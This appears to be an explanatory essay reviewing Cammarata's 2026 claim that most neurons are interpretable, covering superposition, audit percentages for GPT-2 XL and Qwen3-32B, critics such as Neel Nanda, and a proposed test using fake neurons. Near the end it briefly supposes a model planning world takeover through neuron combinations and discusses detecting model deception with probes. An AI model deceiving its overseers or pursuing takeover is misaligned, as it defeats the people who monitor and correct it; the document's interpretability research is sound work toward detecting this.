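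Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, after two weeks of public argument. According to Head Topics, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The new label doesn't change the neuron's activations, so it doesn't make the neuron a better cat detector. If the neuron fires on 120 cats, 120 cars and 60 other V shapes, its precision is 100% for "V shape" but still only 40% for "cat". The label does help in choosing a second neuron to use with it. One that responds to fur would exclude the cars, pool tables and trains, but not the foxes, which also activate 4e:55.

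Cammarata also counts more than a hundred neurons in this model that detect a pose or outline shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He thinks people had looked for neurons that correspond to nouns, which these don't.

### Recursive generalization and superposition

Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for the way a neuron comes to detect more things during training. Its response spreads to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of words containing "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

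Under superposition, by contrast, unrelated concepts would share a neuron because they rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic and Harvard trained small networks that stored more sparse features than they had neurons, and showed that this produced polysemantic neurons. Cammarata doesn't dispute that toy networks can do this, but he argues that it doesn't explain the mixed neurons researchers had found in real ones.

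One of his arguments concerns a circuit in *Zoom In*, in which a car feature apparently spread into a set of dog neurons. He and his co-authors had taken this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that fits the description. If he is right, this set of neurons was never a code for cars, though the argument covers only one set in one network.

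The other argument comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original model. Cammarata trained versions with architectural improvements that became common later, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are then easy to interpret. He also varied the size of the network over a 300-fold range. Neurons in the smallest networks covered coarser categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest networks should instead have had the worst mixtures of unrelated concepts.

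The size comparison is good evidence against superposition as the main cause of messy neuron responses in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which need to represent far more concepts than a photo classifier. In language models, recursive generalization would have to explain cases like the neuron Gurnee and colleagues reported, which responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

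A network could use superposition even if every neuron had an obvious main role. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. A neuron can look polysemantic without superposition because it detects one concept that the observer doesn't have. Conversely, each neuron could have an obvious main role while many neurons' weak activations together carried further concepts. An auditor who checked only main roles would pass every neuron in such a network and miss those further concepts, so the choice to count weak activations affects more than the exact percentage of neurons that pass.

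### What the audits counted

The audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, counts neuron poles instead of neurons. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative ends of its activity. Arora and colleagues' verb-agreement neuron, with the English word "it" at one end and Russian words at the other, has two unrelated functions, one per pole.

| Source of the figure | Model | What was counted | Standard | Result |
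|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | An automatic score, on its most generous version | about 1.7% interpretable |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer language model | Neurons | A person's rating from 0 to 14 | median rating of 0 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons chosen at random | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | about 90%; a further 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood |

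Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to help carry out the GPT-2 XL audit. He says he found results similar to Qwen's in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

The network, the unit, the tools and the standard all changed between the table's 1.7% and 90% figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, although he considers the essay good work.

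The two results for GPT-2 XL concern the same network, and random error in a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points, so nearly all of the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the new tools and the new standard. The old standard was much harder to meet. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of a neuron from text that activated it, then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The 1.7% were neurons whose predicted and real activations matched with a score above 0.7, so the explanation accounted for roughly half of the variation. A neuron can respond mainly to one obvious thing and still score below that, because its weaker activations are hard to predict.

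Moving from 70% to 90% also changes the unit from neurons to poles. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at both poles, and those two jobs may be unrelated. This matters little in GPT-2 XL, whose GELU neurons never output less than about −0.17, but it matters in Qwen3, whose gated neurons can have large outputs of either sign.

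For gated neurons, even a pole may be too coarse a unit. In the OLMo neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the positive pole includes both the "again" cases and stronger outputs that have no clear pattern. An auditor who looked only at the strongest positive examples would miss the "again" cases, which are the most readable part of that pole.

### How Cammarata treats weak activations

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. He says weak activations mostly add related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the small samples he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when he considers only strong activations.

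Thresholds are commonly set at a percentile, or alternatively at a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation. He prefers not to fix one threshold for every neuron and instead accepts each neuron's range and sparsity as the network learned them. His approach is reasonable for understanding one neuron, but in an audit, two people can examine the same neuron down to different activation levels and count different numbers of functions. La Rosa and colleagues, who included weaker activations, judged far more neurons polysemantic than Mu and Andreas had.

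A neuron can appear to have more functions than it does because of the tool used to inspect it. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat". His tool had covered only the preceding text. More generally, a neuron in a language model may be easier to describe by the word it helps to predict than by the words before it.

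Having one main job is also a much weaker requirement than being an accurate detector. Suppose the Titanic neuron fires strongly on 1,000 tokens in passages about the ship and weakly on 3,000 tokens about other voyages and steam engines. An auditor could fairly record one main job with related offshoots. But if any activation above zero counted as a detection, the neuron's precision for "Titanic" would be 25%, and the audit wouldn't show how many passages about the ship the neuron misses.

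### Objections to the standard and to the completeness of the picture

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

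The "iy" neuron illustrates the dispute. "Iy" is related to "diy", and "diy" to "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through "diy". With enough such links, almost any two concepts can be connected. Cammarata anticipates this objection and argues that it matters little where one concept ends and another begins, for example whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. He cares more about why they share a neuron. That may be the right question for a theory of how networks learn, but someone who wants to know what has just activated the neuron still needs to tell "iy" from "do it yourself".

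Automatic methods give quite different counts from Cammarata's. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's responses down into single testable conditions and then groups similar ones. It found about five groups per neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, before a final refinement step. It might, for instance, split one neuron's responses into "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage". Cammarata might well call these two related jobs, or even one. The count depends heavily on the person or program doing the grouping, so five groups per neuron doesn't directly contradict his figures.

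*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes a stricter measure for image models. It scores how clearly a neuron's top images fall into separate clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how different the clusters' meanings are according to an image-text model. It calibrates each score against what would arise by chance, which an informal audit does not do, and multiplies the three, so a low value on any one keeps the index low. But 4e:55 would probably get a high score even if a V shape activates it, since cats and cars form separate clusters with very different names. The index measures whether a neuron fits human categories, and Cammarata argues that many neurons respond to other ones.

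Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. This objection would apply even if every label were right. In a model with a million neurons, the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands yet would number 40,000 to 80,000. The other poles would also have rare additional meanings, which a sample of text may never reveal.

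Others doubted how much the essay adds. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because a short label describes roughly when a neuron is active, while understanding the network would also require knowing how thousands of weights produce that response and what effect it has afterwards.

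Enthusiasm was greatest at OpenAI, where one employee predicted that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers were calmer than people outside the field. OpenAI may also have had a commercial interest. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that the company had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

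### Whether a set of readable neurons is readable

Nanda gives a deliberately absurd example of a combination, in which a neuron for pointed objects takes part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example raises the question of whether a combination's meaning comes from the meanings of its individual neurons.

If each neuron were active exactly when its labelled concept is present, joint firing would mean that both concepts are present, and "a pointed object and socks" would correctly describe the inputs. Real neurons also have offshoots, which make this less reliable. Suppose two neurons each fire on 1,000 tokens, 900 for the labelled concept and 100 for an offshoot. The labelled concepts coincide on 10 tokens, while the offshoots concern the same subject and coincide on 90. If there are no other overlaps, 90% of the tokens on which both neurons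 fire are about something that neither label mentions. Zhang and colleagues found that some intersections of SAE features had such unexpected meanings.

If the offshoots are weak activations, a higher threshold would remove them and make the intersection match the labels better. But a higher threshold would also lower recall, so the threshold needed to interpret a set from its neurons' labels may be higher than the one that gives the best F1.

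Larger sets are also more likely to include an unreadable member. If 90% of poles have one main job and a set's poles are chosen at random, each member has one main job in 73% of sets of three and 35% of sets of ten. An ordinary conjunction can't use the negative poles, because it counts a neuron with a strongly negative output as off. Including them would require conditions such as "below −2" alongside "above 2". Clay and colleagues' detectors use absolute values, which merges the two poles that Cammarata separates.

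Nanda's example concerns what the network does with the combination as well as what the inputs have in common. Labels could fail to capture what the network does in two ways. First, the pair may be a code with its own meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons, where 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". No label for neuron 1 alone would reveal any of these meanings. (The code is also ambiguous, because a cat next to bread activates all three neurons and so indicates a chair as well.) Second, both labels may be right, but the pair may still affect later layers in a way that nobody would guess from them.

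Cammarata's evidence against codes is the *Zoom In* circuit, where no later neuron responds to the supposed combination. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many to check one at a time, but his general approach suggests a quicker method. A combination of neurons in one layer can influence the output only through later parts of the network. If the neurons there are also readable, one that responds to "pointed object and socks" should turn up among them with a describable function. He argues that every explanation constrains its neighbours, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding one part. This method would work less well if a pair's effect were spread thinly over thousands of later neurons, or passed through attention, which has no neurons to label.

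Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, takes a more limited view of neurons. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, before the essay appeared, that MLP layers were already fairly sparse and tractable. But he expected researchers to need other tools for attention and for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

Cammarata has moved away from describing neurons only by what activates them. Hyperdimensional quotes him as now thinking of a neuron as a kind of control flow, whose role is often to open or close a region of the network. On that view, the important fact about two neurons that fire together is what they jointly let through, which can't be determined by looking at the inputs that activate them.

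A researcher who wants to detect deception would normally collect labelled examples and fit a probe. Cammarata expects it to be easier to map the network first and measure deception afterwards. He considers "deception" a useful starting point that probably covers several finer mechanisms, which one can find only by inspecting the network. A probe can be accurate whether or not anyone can read the neurons it uses. If they are readable, though, a researcher can look at the neurons with the largest weights and see whether the probe responds to deception or to something that accompanies it in the examples. Astral Codex Ten reports that maps of SAE features generally failed to outperform simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection, so researchers would have to show that a readable map of neurons does better.

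### A test that could decide between the two sides

Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that the essay distinguishes observations from proposed explanations and speculation. The responses of 4e:55, the growth of the "iy" neuron and the effects of retraining InceptionV1 are observations. So are the audit percentages, though they depend on someone's judgement about what counts as one job. It is conjecture that networks in general learn by a single principle and that understanding becomes easier as the map fills in. Cammarata calls it highly speculative that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs.

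The disagreement about the standard could be settled with fake neurons. A researcher would combine the strongest examples of two unrelated poles into one list, mix such lists with real ones, and ask the same judge which of them have one main job. If c is the true share of real poles with one main job, φ is the share of fakes that the judge accepts, and the judge recognises every pole that does have one main job, then

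share accepted = c + (1 − c)φ.

If 90% are accepted and φ is 10%, the true share would be 89%, and Cammarata's estimate would be about right. If φ is 80%, the true share would be only 50%, and Nanda would be right that the standard is too loose.

Combinations should be tested by having someone who sees only the labels of two neurons predict which new texts activate both, and how the model's output changes when a researcher switches off each neuron alone and then both. The texts should include the concepts at their natural frequency, so that precision and recall are meaningful. The pairs should include some that the network appears to use together, since most random pairs will do nothing of interest. If the labels predict the joint firing and joint effect about as well as they predict those of single neurons, then readable neurons can form a readable set. If the joint effects are large and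 the labels don't predict them, Nanda's worry about combinations is justified, even if each neuron is easy to read on its own.
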